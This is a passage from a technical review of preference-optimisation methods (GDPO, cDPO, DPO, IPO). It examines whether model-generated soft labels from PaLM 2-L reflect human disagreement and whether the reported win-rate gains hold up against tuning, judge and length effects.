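The same weighting can mislead when the deciding comparison has a label near 0.5. Suppose the rewards of A, B and C are instead 2, 2.2 and −1, with 150 comparisons of A with C, 100 of B with C and 100 of A with B. DPO on majority labels then favours B, which is correct. GDPO and cDPO favour A, because the comparison between A and B has a label of only 0.55 and hardly counts. If Bradley-Terry holds, such mistakes lose little reward, because a label near 0.5 means a small reward gap, here 0.2. They could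 be serious if the label is near 0.5 because two groups want opposite things.

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implied reward of each training answer. A penalty steers these numbers towards the part of the reward that can't affect the best policy the model can represent, so fitting that part no longer distorts the policy. They trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. They didn't test soft labels or GDPO. Their theory is most accurate when β is large and the policy stays near the reference model, but a model with billions of parameters may fit most of its training pairs individually. The weights would then have more influence on how it answers prompts that aren't in the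 training data.

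## Whether model-generated probabilities can stand in for human votes

Furuta and colleagues justify geometric averaging by pointing to differences between people, but a language model, PaLM 2-L, supplied every soft label used for training in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*. They leave human voting to future work, citing its cost. Ten votes on each of the roughly 60,000 training pairs in Plasma Plan would have meant about 600,000 judgements. If the model's probabilities differ from human vote shares, the method may still produce good text, but $2\hat p - 1$ would not measure agreement between people.

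### How PaLM 2-L made the labels

The judge model was a version of PaLM 2-L trained to follow instructions. Its prompt contained the context, the two answers and an ending such as "The more preferable output is:". Furuta and colleagues took the log-probabilities $s_1$ and $s_2$ that the judge gave to the tokens "(1)" and "(2)" and applied a softmax:

$$\hat p_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}}.$$

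The paper describes this as assuming the Bradley-Terry model, with the log-probabilities as rewards. Since $e^{s_1}$ is the probability of the token "(1)", the formula rescales the two tokens' probabilities to sum to 1. If the judge gives 0.6 to "(1)", 0.2 to "(2)" and the rest to other tokens, the label is 0.75.

Judge models often favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. To reduce this bias, the researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the two probabilities. Averaging keeps position bias from deciding the winner, but it makes the bias look like disagreement. If the judge gives the short mortgage answer 0.9 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the label is 0.7, just as it would be if the judge had given 0.7 both times. A judge that always chose the first answer with near certainty would give every pair a label of about 0.5, and GDPO would learn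 almost nothing from the dataset.

The binary labels for DPO and the other baselines came from the same probabilities, not from the human labels in the original datasets. This makes the comparison between methods fairer, but it also means every method learned PaLM 2-L's preferences.

On the original pairs from Reddit TL;DR and Anthropic Helpful, most labels were either between 0.5 and 0.55 or above 0.95. Anthropic Harmless had more labels in between. With agreement factors mostly near 0 or 1, GDPO does little more than drop the doubtful pairs and run DPO on the rest. The researchers therefore built new pairs with closer competition:

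| Dataset | What each pair contains | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | the original winner and a PaLM 2-L answer | 93,000 |
| Anthropic Helpful | the original winner and a PaLM 2-L answer | 44,000 |
| Anthropic Harmless | the original winner and a PaLM 2-L answer | 42,000 |
| Plasma Plan | a human-written plan and a PaLM 2-L plan | 60,000 |
| Plasma Plan Skewed | Plasma Plan without labels of 0.8 or more | 30,000 |
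| Plasma Plan Stairs | Plasma Plan with steadily fewer pairs as labels rise from 0.65 to 0.9 | 27,000 |

The new pairs have more labels of moderate confidence, although the TL;DR labels still cluster near 0.5. In Plasma Plan Skewed, every agreement factor is below 0.6. Furuta and colleagues argue that such distributions can occur in practice when capable models write both answers. They found similar distributions when PaLM 2-L compared its own plans with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But these are distributions of the judge's probabilities, and human votes on the same plans could be spread quite differently.

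### What a label of 0.7 could mean

A label of 0.7 for the short mortgage answer could express the judge's uncertainty, the closeness of the two answers in quality, or the share of people who prefer the short one. These can differ. If the judge can't determine whether the repayment schedule contains an arithmetic error, it may give the short answer 0.7 even though everyone who checked the sums would prefer the same answer. Two answers that differ only by a typo are close in quality, but nearly every rater would choose the one without the typo. A judge that could predict exactly how people divide over the mortgage pair could report 0.7 with no uncertainty.

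The Bradley-Terry model relates vote shares to quality, but there is no comparable link between a token probability and a vote share. The labelling model is asked which answer is better, not how many people would choose it.

Each reading of a soft label gives a different reason for a smaller update. An uncertain judge may have picked the wrong winner. If two answers are nearly equal in quality, learning which is better gains little. If people are divided, pushing the model strongly towards one answer makes it worse for those who prefer the other. Furuta and colleagues introduce soft labels as a way to represent differences between individuals, but they interpret a label of 0.5 as meaning that the answers are equally good.

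The judge's uncertainty might be adequate for training, since an informative judge's mistakes would cluster near a probability of 0.5, where GDPO's updates are small. But filtering out errors is a different purpose from representing people who disagree.

### Agreement on the winner

Furuta and colleagues did compare PaLM 2-L with human judgement on 861 pairs from Plasma Plan, each with one plan by PaLM 2-L and one by GPT-3.5:

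| | Human chose PaLM 2-L's plan | Human chose GPT-3.5's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Judge chose PaLM 2-L's plan | 358 | 77 |
| Judge chose GPT-3.5's plan | 84 | 342 |

The judge and the humans agreed on 700 pairs, or 81.3%. The judge also showed no sign of favouring its own model's plans, since it chose them 435 times and the humans chose them 442 times.

This is decent evidence that PaLM 2-L usually picks the same winner as people do, but it doesn't test the probabilities. Replacing every label above 0.5 with 0.99 would leave all 861 verdicts and the 81.3% agreement unchanged, but it would erase the differences between contested and clear pairs, which GDPO needs. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) similarly proves that when judges are scored on accuracy, the best possible judge predicts the majority vote on every item, which doesn't require estimating the size of the minority.

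*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compares two ways of getting a distribution of opinions from a model, across 120 experimental settings. Asking the model what proportion of annotators would choose each label predicted their disagreement better, while repeatedly sampling the model's own answer predicted the majority label better. PaLM 2-L's labels seem closer to the sampling method, because they are based on token probabilities, which repeated sampling of the verdict would converge to. They may therefore share its weakness in predicting disagreement.

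### Comparing judges with human votes

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured the gap between model judges' preferences and averaged human judgements on 1,814 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. GPT-4o scored each answer separately on a scale from 1 to 9. Using only its most likely score gave a mean squared error of 0.145, and using the average of its whole score distribution reduced the error to 0.097. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the same change reduced the error from 0.142 to 0.104.

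Always predicting 0.5 would give an error of at least 0.156, because humans were unanimous on 1,132 of the comparisons. The judges' distributions therefore contain information about human preferences, but an error of 0.097 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.31, which is large for labels that run from 0.5 to 1. Some of that error comes from the small number of human votes. The dataset has 3,355 human judgements, fewer than two per comparison on average, so many "unanimous" results probably reflect a single person. Even a judge that predicted the true vote shares exactly would have a substantial error on this test.

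Wang and colleagues also found that the most accurate setup was not the best calibrated. When GPT-4o compared two answers directly, it picked winners most accurately if it reasoned first and then chose between two options, but a five-option scale without reasoning had a 31% lower squared error. Reasoning narrowed the judge's distribution, reducing its average standard deviation on MT-Bench from 0.114 to 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gives a likely explanation, which is that a judge that reasons in text reaches its conclusion before the verdict, so the verdict token only copies that conclusion.

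This matters for GDPO's labels because the training prompts for TL;DR and Anthropic Helpful asked PaLM 2-L for a rationale. If writing a rationale makes the judge nearly certain in each order of the two responses, the averaged label will be close to 1 when both orders give the same winner and close to 0.5 when they don't, which matches the two clusters in the original pairs. The prompt for Anthropic Harmless asked for a choice directly, and its labels were more spread out. Rationales can't be the whole explanation, since the new pairs had more labels in between and were apparently labelled with the same prompts. Still, a label near 0.5 may often reflect position bias rather than two responses of similar quality.

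High confidence is also a problem in other kinds of judging. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports that models deciding whether a document was relevant had average token-level confidence above 95% for both correct and incorrect verdicts. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a judge of persuasive arguments matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, while pairs of humans agreed 56.0% of the time. Yet the correlation between the judge's choices and the share of people preferring each argument was only 0.49. The judge's probabilities might have correlated somewhat better, since a binary choice can't follow a share perfectly.

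The most relevant test asks whether models can tell divided pairs from agreed ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, used individual human judgements from MultiPref, which has four per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Raters disagreed on the winner in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, after the researchers excluded pairs with only ties and slight preferences. They attribute most of the disagreement to taste or ambiguous prompts, not mistakes. (The usual public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so anyone who trains on it never sees the pairs for which soft labels matter most.) A judge model then compared the answers, with the option of calling a tie. The table gives the share of pairs for which it named a winner:

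| Human judgements | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Divided | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly divided | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge named a winner about as often when people were strongly divided as when they agreed. It was better at recognising ties, so it may detect when two responses are close in quality but not when people disagree about them.

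Zhang and colleagues also ranked pairs by how far a reward model's preference probability was from 0.5. That distance is half the agreement factor, so the ranking in effect tests whether $2\hat p - 1$ can identify pairs that divided annotators. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair ranks as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed one, where guessing gives 0.5. Reward models trained on majority labels scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2. Models trained on every vote separately should in theory recover the vote shares, but they also scored below 0.5, at 0.438 and 0.489.

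These probabilities came from reward models with 8 billion parameters, not from PaLM 2-L's token probabilities, so the result doesn't directly refute GDPO's labels. But anyone who wants to read a model's probability as a vote share now needs evidence that the two match.

Training a model to predict disagreement works somewhat better. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to output a mean and a variance for each answer and to match the distribution of human judgements. Their models scored 0.615 and 0.582 on the same test and predicted preferences as accurately as ordinary reward models. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) similarly trains judge models to minimise the KL divergence from human rating distributions. Both methods need several human judgements per item, at least for a training set.

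Letting several models vote costs less, but their votes are not independent. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared answers containing advertisements, and pairs of judges gave the same verdict 73% of the time when the advertisements were labeled. The majority vote of all eight matched human preferences less closely than a single 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences.

### Votes from a handful of raters

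Human votes measure the right quantity, but a few of them measure it badly. Suppose a population is evenly divided on a pair. With three raters, the vote is 3 to 0 one way or the other a quarter of the time, giving an agreement factor of 1. Otherwise it is 2 to 1, with a factor of 1/3. The average is

$$\tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac34 \times \tfrac13 = 0.5,$$

although the true factor is 0. The same calculation for other cases gives:

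| True share $p^*$ | True agreement factor | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.246 |
| 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.580 | 0.492 | 0.424 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.905 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

The error is greatest for pairs that divide the population evenly, where accuracy matters most for GDPO. With three raters, such a pair gets on average 86% of the weight of a 70-to-30 pair, when it should get none. Even with 100 raters, its average weighting factor would be about 0.08 instead of zero. *Eye of Judgement* (2025) notes a similar effect in its measure of consensus, where three annotators who choose at random among three labels appear to have a consensus of about 0.63.

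A developer can shrink these inflated factors by adding one imaginary vote to each side. With three raters, this lowers the tied pair's average factor from 0.5 to 0.3, but it also lowers a unanimous pair's factor from 1 to 0.6. DPO-PRO allows for error in the label for a similar purpose.

Model labels don't have this problem, since PaLM 2-L gives the same probabilities each time it sees the same prompt. Human votes therefore give a noisy estimate of the vote share, while the model gives a precise number whose relation to the vote share is unknown. A reasonable compromise would be to collect many votes on each of a few hundred pairs and use them to check the model's probabilities and, if necessary, recalibrate them.

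### Weighting by a weak model's confidence

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, use small models as annotators. In most of their experiments, they train a reward model with 125 million or 500 million parameters on 30% of a dataset's human labels. It then labels the other 70%, and a larger model learns from those labels. If the small model's implied preference probability for its chosen answer is $\hat p$, their method, CW-DPO, minimises

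$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[(2\hat p - 1)\log\sigma(h_\theta)\big].$$

The weight is GDPO's agreement factor, but it is applied outside the logistic function. Both methods take the same first step at equal β. In the same idealised calculation as for GDPO, CW-DPO gives $h + e^h = (2\hat p - 1)t + 1$, so pairs with higher labels always have larger margins. At $t = 1000$, the margin is 4.6 for a label of 0.55 and 6.9 for a label of 1. GDPO's margin for the 0.55 pair would be 21.8 at the same $t$.

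A model trained with CW-DPO using 20% of the human labels outperformed one trained with ordinary DPO on all of them. Using ordinary DPO on only the 30% of pairs the small model was most confident about also beat training on human labels. One plausible reason is that the small model learns from thousands of single votes and averages out some of their noise.

The evidence is limited because each result comes from a single run, in which a reward model compared the trained model's answers with those of its fine-tuned starting model. The starting models also differed, because each was fine-tuned on the answers that its own set of labels favoured. Afzali and colleagues call the weight "well-calibrated" because it lies between 0 and 1, but establishing calibration would require comparing it with how often people agree. Their results support using confidence as a training weight but do not show that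 it measures disagreement in a population.

### Adapting to a population from 500 labels

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, want to adapt models to groups whose preferences a general-purpose judge may not know. They first tested whether instruction-tuned models could label preference pairs themselves. Agreement with the existing labels, in percent, was:

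| Dataset | Qwen 3, 0.6B | Llama 3.2, 1B | Llama 3.2, 3B | Gemma 3, 4B | Qwen 3, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic conversations | 49.6 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 51.2 | 47.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 50.2 | 50.0 | 54.4 | 63.4 | 71.2 |
| Nectar | 49.8 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 85.0 | 89.9 |

The two smallest models scored at chance on every dataset, and no model did noticeably better than chance on Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations. Furuta and colleagues drew two of their main datasets from these conversations, but their check against human judgement covered only Plasma Plan. PaLM 2-L may well judge the conversations better than a 14-billion-parameter model does, though its 81.3% agreement with humans on everyday plans doesn't establish that.

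Galatolo and Beloucif instead trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on 500 labelled pairs and used it to label up to 50,000 more. On the Anthropic data, the probe was right 57% to 62% of the time. The researchers consider this close to the ceiling because human annotators agree with each other about 63% of the time. But a judge that always predicted the majority's choice could score from 63% to about 75%, depending on how disagreement is spread across pairs, so there may be more room for improvement than they suggest.

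With 500 human labels for each approach, DPO on the probe's labels beat DPO on the human labels alone for four of five models. The largest model won 47.0% of comparisons and lost 28.6%. Direct training caught up once it had between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels. The probe was useful for choosing winners but poorly calibrated, and keeping only its confident labels barely improved label accuracy. Afzali and colleagues did gain from confident labels, perhaps because their annotators learned from tens of thousands of human labels. A developer therefore needs to check a model's confidence for each annotator and dataset before using it as an agreement factor.

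The last experiment used PRISM, whose raters come from many countries. In a pretrained model, the average activations for preferred and rejected answers differed clearly. In the instruction-tuned version, the difference was much smaller or absent. The researchers take this as a sign that aligned models are poor judges for people with other preferences. They then trained a probe on 500 labels from people aged 18 to 24 in Africa. The resulting model wrote answers closer to the group's preferred answers than a model trained on all of the group's labels did in six of eight setups, according to the paper's table (seven according to its text). The researchers measured closeness by similarity between text embeddings, which captures style better than quality.

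A true preference probability depends on whose preferences are counted. The share of young Africans who prefer the short mortgage answer, for example, may differ from the share of InstructGPT's contractors who do. PaLM 2-L's labelling prompts don't specify a population. To use its probabilities as vote shares, a developer would have to decide whose votes to predict and collect at least some votes from those people.

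## Whether scaling by agreement produces better text

In the main experiments of *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, models trained with GDPO had higher win rates than models trained with DPO on all six datasets, mostly by 2 to 3 points. This lead is probably not due to chance, though it may be specific to one judge. GDPO's lead over cDPO was much larger on planning data, up to 37 points. Furuta and colleagues explain it with a general argument against fitting preference probabilities, but it could come largely from the choice of β.

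### Win rates on PaLM 2-XS

Furuta and colleagues ran these experiments in 2024 on PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. They first fine-tuned it on half of the preferred answers for the summarisation and conversation datasets, and on plans generated by PaLM 2-L for the planning datasets. The fine-tuned model served as both the starting policy and the reference model. They then did preference training on between 27,000 and 93,000 pairs per dataset.

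Each trained model then answered test prompts with greedy decoding: 1,000 from Reddit TL;DR, 1,639 from Anthropic Helpful, 1,614 from Anthropic Harmless and 861 from Plasma Plan. PaLM 2-L and GPT-4 wrote reference answers to the same prompts. PaLM 2-L, which had also labelled the training data, compared each model answer with a reference answer in both orders, and the researchers averaged the two probabilities it gave that the model's answer was better. The binary win rate is the share of prompts on which this average is at least 0.5. The percentage win rate is the mean of these averages. If the average were 0.6 on every prompt, the binary rate would be 100% and the percentage rate 60%.

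The binary win rates, in percent, were:

| Training data | DPO v. PaLM 2-L | cDPO | GDPO | DPO v. GPT-4 | cDPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | 16.90 | 17.20 | 19.30 | 4.00 | 3.80 | 4.70 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 86.21 | 83.28 | 88.90 | 16.23 | 16.11 | 19.83 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 75.40 | 74.97 | 77.70 | 41.02 | 39.53 | 43.31 |
| Plasma Plan | 83.16 | 75.96 | 85.48 | 66.20 | 35.66 | 72.36 |
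| Plasma Plan Skewed | 84.79 | 68.64 | 86.88 | 67.60 | 44.60 | 72.36 |
| Plasma Plan Stairs | 82.81 | 73.17 | 84.32 | 65.85 | 46.23 | 68.87 |

Against PaLM 2-L, GDPO wins on 20 more of the 861 plans in Plasma Plan than DPO does, and on 24 more of the 1,000 summaries in TL;DR. Furuta and colleagues emphasise that geometric averaging helps most when labels of moderate confidence dominate. That holds for GDPO's lead over cDPO, but its lead over DPO against PaLM 2-L is slightly smaller on the three planning datasets (1.5 to 2.3 points) than on the other three (2.3 to 2.7). The lead is no larger on Plasma Plan Skewed, which has no labels of 0.8 or above, than on the full Plasma Plan. Against GPT-4, the lead over DPO is larger on the planning datasets, at 3.0 to 6.2 points, but there is little room for a difference on TL;DR, where every method wins about 4% of the time.

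DPO and GDPO both scored about 1.5 points higher against PaLM 2-L when trained on Plasma Plan Skewed than on the full dataset, even though Skewed is half the size and has none of the clearest pairs. This fits poorly with the idea that clear pairs deserve the most weight, although a difference that small could easily be noise.

GDPO's leads are smaller on the percentage measure. On Plasma Plan against PaLM 2-L, GDPO scored 64.83% and DPO 63.88%. Across all twelve comparisons, GDPO's lead ranged from 0.05 to 2.1 points and averaged 1.2. If the judge's probabilities were vote shares, this measure would be the more important one, because it would give the share of people who prefer the trained model's answers. GDPO's average lead would then amount to about one more person in a hundred.

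Furuta and colleagues also had the judge compare the geometric methods directly with their baselines, for instance GDPO with DPO or GIPO with cIPO. The geometric methods won about 70% of these comparisons on average. A 70% win rate is compatible with an effect of only 2 points, because a binary win rate ignores the size of each preference. If GDPO's plans were slightly better than DPO's on seven prompts in ten, both models could still beat PaLM 2-L's plans about equally often. The 70% average also includes comparisons with cDPO and cIPO, so it doesn't measure the lead over DPO alone.

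Switching between DPO and IPO often mattered more than adding geometric averaging. Plain IPO, trained on binary labels, beat GDPO on the summarisation and conversation datasets and did far worse on Plasma Plan. The binary win rates against PaLM 2-L, in percent, were:

| Training data | IPO | GIPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | 20.40 | 21.90 | 19.30 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 91.09 | 92.56 | 88.90 |
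| Anthropic Harmless | 80.36 | 87.24 | 77.70 |
| Plasma Plan | 56.21 | 58.65 | 85.48 |

The starting model already won 47.74% of comparisons on Plasma Plan, so IPO training achieved little there. On Plasma Plan Skewed, IPO finished at 47.62%, just below the starting model. IPO's failure on Plasma Plan may well be a tuning problem. Furuta and colleagues took its β from another paper's recommendation and report no sweep over it, but IPO can need careful settings. Viano and colleagues used length normalisation, a β of 0.8 and a reduced learning rate for IPO in their comparison.

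Some results in the paper look like copying errors. On Anthropic Harmless against GPT-4, IPO and ROPO have the same binary and percentage win rates to two decimal places, and so do cIPO and GROPO. GIPO and GROPO match in the same way on TL;DR against GPT-4. Two models are very unlikely to tie on both measures. None of these entries appears in the tables above.

The average gains at the foot of the paper's tables are also unreliable, because the researchers calculated them in several ways. One average gain of 3.18 points depends mostly on a percentage win rate of 36.90% for cIPO. The binary rate beside it is 63.10%, and the two sum to 100%, so the 36.90% is probably a loss rate entered by mistake.

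### Original pairs, Gemma and online training

Furuta and colleagues repeated the TL;DR and Anthropic experiments with the datasets' original pairs, whose soft labels were mostly near 0.5 or 1. GDPO's lead over DPO against PaLM 2-L was smaller, at 1.4 to 1.8 points. Against GPT-4 on TL;DR, DPO scored slightly higher than GDPO (6.70% to 6.40%). Against the datasets' own preferred answers, cDPO scored higher than DPO on TL;DR (65.80% to 63.00%) and Harmless (77.82% to 76.08%), and was within 0.3 points of GDPO on both.

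The researchers also conclude that widely spread soft labels produce better models than labels near the extremes. On Harmless, GDPO's win rate against PaLM 2-L rose from 67.91% with the original pairs to 77.70% with the new ones. But the win rate of DPO, which uses only which answer won, also rose, from 66.48% to 75.40%. The new pairs contain answers by PaLM 2-L, which probably account for most of the improvement. On TL;DR, every method did worse with the new pairs.

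To check that the results weren't particular to PaLM 2-XS, they trained two of Google's open Gemma models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, on the planning datasets. The binary win rates against PaLM 2-L, in percent, were:

| Model and training data | DPO | cDPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, Plasma Plan | 57.14 | 50.52 | 60.86 |
| Gemma-2B, Skewed | 58.19 | 49.83 | 59.93 |
| Gemma-2B, Stairs | 56.79 | 49.48 | 58.54 |
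| Gemma-7B, Plasma Plan | 79.56 | 74.33 | 82.58 |
| Gemma-7B, Skewed | 78.63 | 73.52 | 82.23 |
| Gemma-7B, Stairs | 75.49 | 71.89 | 80.37 |

The methods rank in the same order in every row, but two of the Gemma-7B results are doubtful. DPO's binary and percentage rates on Plasma Plan are identical to those for PaLM 2-XS in the noise test with 30% of labels flipped, and cDPO's rates on Stairs also match an entry in that test. At least one number in each match is probably wrong, which also makes the noise test less reliable.

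In the online tests, the policy wrote two new answers to each Plasma Plan prompt during training, so labels had to be produced quickly. Furuta and colleagues tried labels from a separate reward model of the same size as the policy and from self-preference, which uses the policy's own implied probability $\sigma(h_\theta)$ as a fixed label for its two answers. GDPO did best with both kinds of label, and its advantage was larger with self-preference, which the researchers' slides describe as "inaccurate in many cases".

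The self-preference test measures how each loss handles the policy's own guesses, which add no new information about what people want. DPO treats every guess as certain. At a margin of 0.2, where the self-preference label is 0.55, DPO's gradient factor is 0.45 and GDPO's is 0.05. At a margin of 1, they are 0.27 and 0.18. DPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs where the policy is least sure, while GDPO mostly reinforces choices that the policy already makes clearly, which gives GDPO a sensible advantage when labels are poor.

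cDPO can't learn anything from self-preference labels. Its gradient factor is $\hat p - \sigma(h_\theta)$, which is always zero when the label $\hat p$ is $\sigma(h_\theta)$ itself. The self-preference test therefore doesn't measure how well cDPO trains on real labels.

### The objective-mismatch argument

cDPO's low scores on the planning datasets need an explanation, because in theory a perfect cDPO fit to accurate labels recovers the best policy. Furuta and colleagues call their explanation objective mismatch: a model can predict preferences well and still write poor text if its most likely output has a low reward.

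The researchers illustrate this with the toy problem of 100 actions, where the policy is the data distribution multiplied by $e^{r}$. The training data cluster around the 20th and 70th actions, and the 70th has the higher reward. Suppose action 20 is three times as common and the true reward gap is 0.8. With an accurate reward, the policy favours action 20 by $3/e^{0.8}$, or about 1.3 to 1. If a method exaggerates the gap to 2, the policy favours action 70 by $e^{2}/3$, or about 2.5 to 1. DPO and GDPO can therefore do well in this problem by overstating the reward, which the researchers criticise in DPO as over-optimisation. Dividing the accurate reward by a β of 0.4 would produce the same policy.

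The evidence from real language models is a classification test on Plasma Plan. Each test pair had one plan by PaLM 2-L and one by a person, GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. The researchers checked whether the trained policy's implied preference probability favored the same plan as the judge. All three methods did well on the pairs with human plans, which resemble the training data, including DPO, at 94.0% accuracy. DPO's accuracy fell to 61.6% on pairs with GPT-4 plans and 66.3% on pairs with GPT-3.5 plans, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. GDPO's accuracy fell less. cDPO had the best average accuracy, but its plans had the lowest win rates of the three.

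This shows that DPO on majority labels predicts poorly outside its training data. It is weaker evidence for a conflict between predicting preferences and writing well, because accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin. If a policy were moved back towards the reference model until all its margins were a tenth of their size, it would rank every pair as before and keep the same accuracy, but greedy decoding would produce text much like the reference model's. Any method that learns the right ranking but moves the policy too little should therefore predict well and produce mediocre text. cDPO does move the policy less than DPO, as the measured reward gaps showed.

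The mismatch also isn't consistent across datasets. cDPO did slightly better than DPO on TL;DR against PaLM 2-L, in several comparisons with the original pairs, and in the joint test of helpfulness and harmlessness. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) report better policies from Margin Matching Preference Optimization, which sets soft target probabilities from the difference in quality between two answers. If fitting soft targets generally damaged a model's writing, their method shouldn't have produced better policies.

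A weaker version of the argument has good theoretical support. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) points out that the DPO loss and the win rate are different functions of the policy. The win rate is the average probability that a rater prefers the policy's answer to a reference answer. The DPO loss averages the logarithms of the policy's implied probabilities, weighted by how often raters make each choice. In simulations with β = 1, some policies have both a lower DPO loss and a lower win rate than others, so reducing the loss doesn't guarantee better text. GDPO's loss isn't a win rate either, so this result doesn't favour GDPO over cDPO.

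### The missing β sweep for cDPO

Furuta and colleagues trained DPO and GDPO on Plasma Plan with values of β from 0.1 to 0.5. DPO did best at 0.1 and GDPO at 0.3, and GDPO's best result was higher than DPO's. This rules out the simplest objection, that DPO would have matched GDPO if it had also used a β of 0.3. However, 0.1 was the lowest value tested, so DPO might have done better still at 0.05.

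TL;DR is the only main dataset on which DPO and GDPO used the same β, 0.5. DPO's win rate there was only 0.7 points above the starting model's 16.20%, which suggests that this β was too high for DPO. GDPO's agreement factor lowers the effective β, and it does so a lot on TL;DR because the labels cluster near 0.5. GDPO's lead on TL;DR could come partly from this lower effective β.

The sweep left out cDPO, which used β = 0.1 on the planning datasets. β matters more for cDPO than for DPO or GDPO, because it determines where cDPO's loss is lowest. In terms of the difference in log-ratios between the two answers, the lowest point for a single pair is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$:

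| Label $\hat p$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.05$ | $\beta = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.7 | 8.5 | 16.9 | 42.4 |
| 0.8 | 13.9 | 27.7 | 69.3 |

Agarwal and colleagues' longer DPO run, also with β = 0.1, reached an average difference of 73. At the same β, cDPO stops increasing the difference for a pair with a label of 0.7 when it reaches 8.5. If the best plans for this judge lie far from the reference model, cDPO with β = 0.1 isn't meant to reach them.

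This explanation fits the results against PaLM 2-L. Every label in Plasma Plan Skewed is below 0.8, so cDPO's targets are all fairly close to the reference model. cDPO's win rate fell from 75.96% on the full dataset to 68.64% on Skewed, while DPO and GDPO, which have no finite target, improved slightly. The results against GPT-4 don't fit, because cDPO did worse on the full dataset (35.66%) than on Skewed (44.60%). It's unclear why training on the full dataset would raise cDPO's win rate against PaLM 2-L's plans but lower it against GPT-4's. The 37-point gap between GDPO and cDPO on the full dataset depends on that odd result, so the gaps of 23 to 28 points on the two variants are probably a better measure of the difference between the methods against GPT-4.

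Training cDPO with smaller values of β would settle much of this. If cDPO with a β of 0.04 or 0.02 performed as well as GDPO, the supposed mismatch would be mostly a matter of tuning. If it still did much worse at every value, the case against fitting probabilities would be much stronger.

### One judge and one training run

PaLM 2-L labelled the training pairs, helped choose the checkpoints and scored the final answers. On Plasma Plan, even the judging prompt was the same for training and evaluation. GPT-4 supplied reference answers but did not judge any outputs, so it doesn't provide an independent evaluation. The experiments therefore measure how well each method trains a model to produce answers that PaLM 2-L prefers. GDPO has an advantage here because it uses PaLM 2-L's preference probabilities, while DPO uses only which answer PaLM 2-L preferred.

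No human raters compared the trained models' answers. In the earlier check on plans, people and the judge, PaLM 2-L, agreed 81.3% of the time. If the judge erred at random in the other 18.7% of cases, a model whose plans people always preferred would have a win rate of only 81.3%, yet GDPO's win rate on Plasma Plan was 85.48%. The judge may be more reliable when one plan is clearly better, or the policy may have learned to produce plans that this judge rates highly. It's also a bit suspicious that a small model beat GPT-4 on 72% of plans but on only 5% of summaries.

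Longer answers might score better with the judge. The Plasma Plan prompt, for example, asks for "complete" and "informative" plans, which could favour longer ones. In Furuta and colleagues' sample plans for the goal "grab other dirty laundry", cDPO's has three steps, DPO's six and GDPO's seven. For "accept survey hit", the plans have six, eight and eleven steps, and GDPO's ends with closing the survey session. Two prompts are weak evidence, and one of the GROPO samples is shorter than its ROPO counterpart. But the researchers report no results that control for length, and their rule for choosing checkpoints favours models whose answers are close to the maximum length.

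Correcting for length can change a win rate substantially, depending on the correction method. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, a DPO model had a win rate of 54.9% without correction, 54.7% with a length-controlled measure and 43.8% with a length-filtered one.

Each result also comes from a single training run. Furuta and colleagues report that GDPO's improvements over DPO and cDPO are statistically significant (p < 0.01) on a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired scores. Such a test can show that two particular models differ, but not how much the result would change if someone retrained both with a different random seed.

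*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* reports a DPO win rate of 54.89 ± 2.82, apparently over repeated runs, which gives a rough idea of the variation between runs. If 2.82 is a standard deviation and GDPO varies as much as DPO, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 4 points. GDPO's lead is smaller than that in most rows of the main table.

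The consistency of the results is more convincing than the gap between the methods in any single comparison. GDPO had a higher win rate than DPO against PaLM 2-L on all six datasets with PaLM 2-XS, and in the five Gemma comparisons where the DPO result isn't in doubt. If the two methods were equally good and the eleven comparisons were independent, the chance of GDPO winning all of them would be about 1 in 2,000. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because the planning datasets share pairs and test prompts, but luck with random seeds is still unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Differences in tuning, or a judge's bias toward something like length, could explain it.

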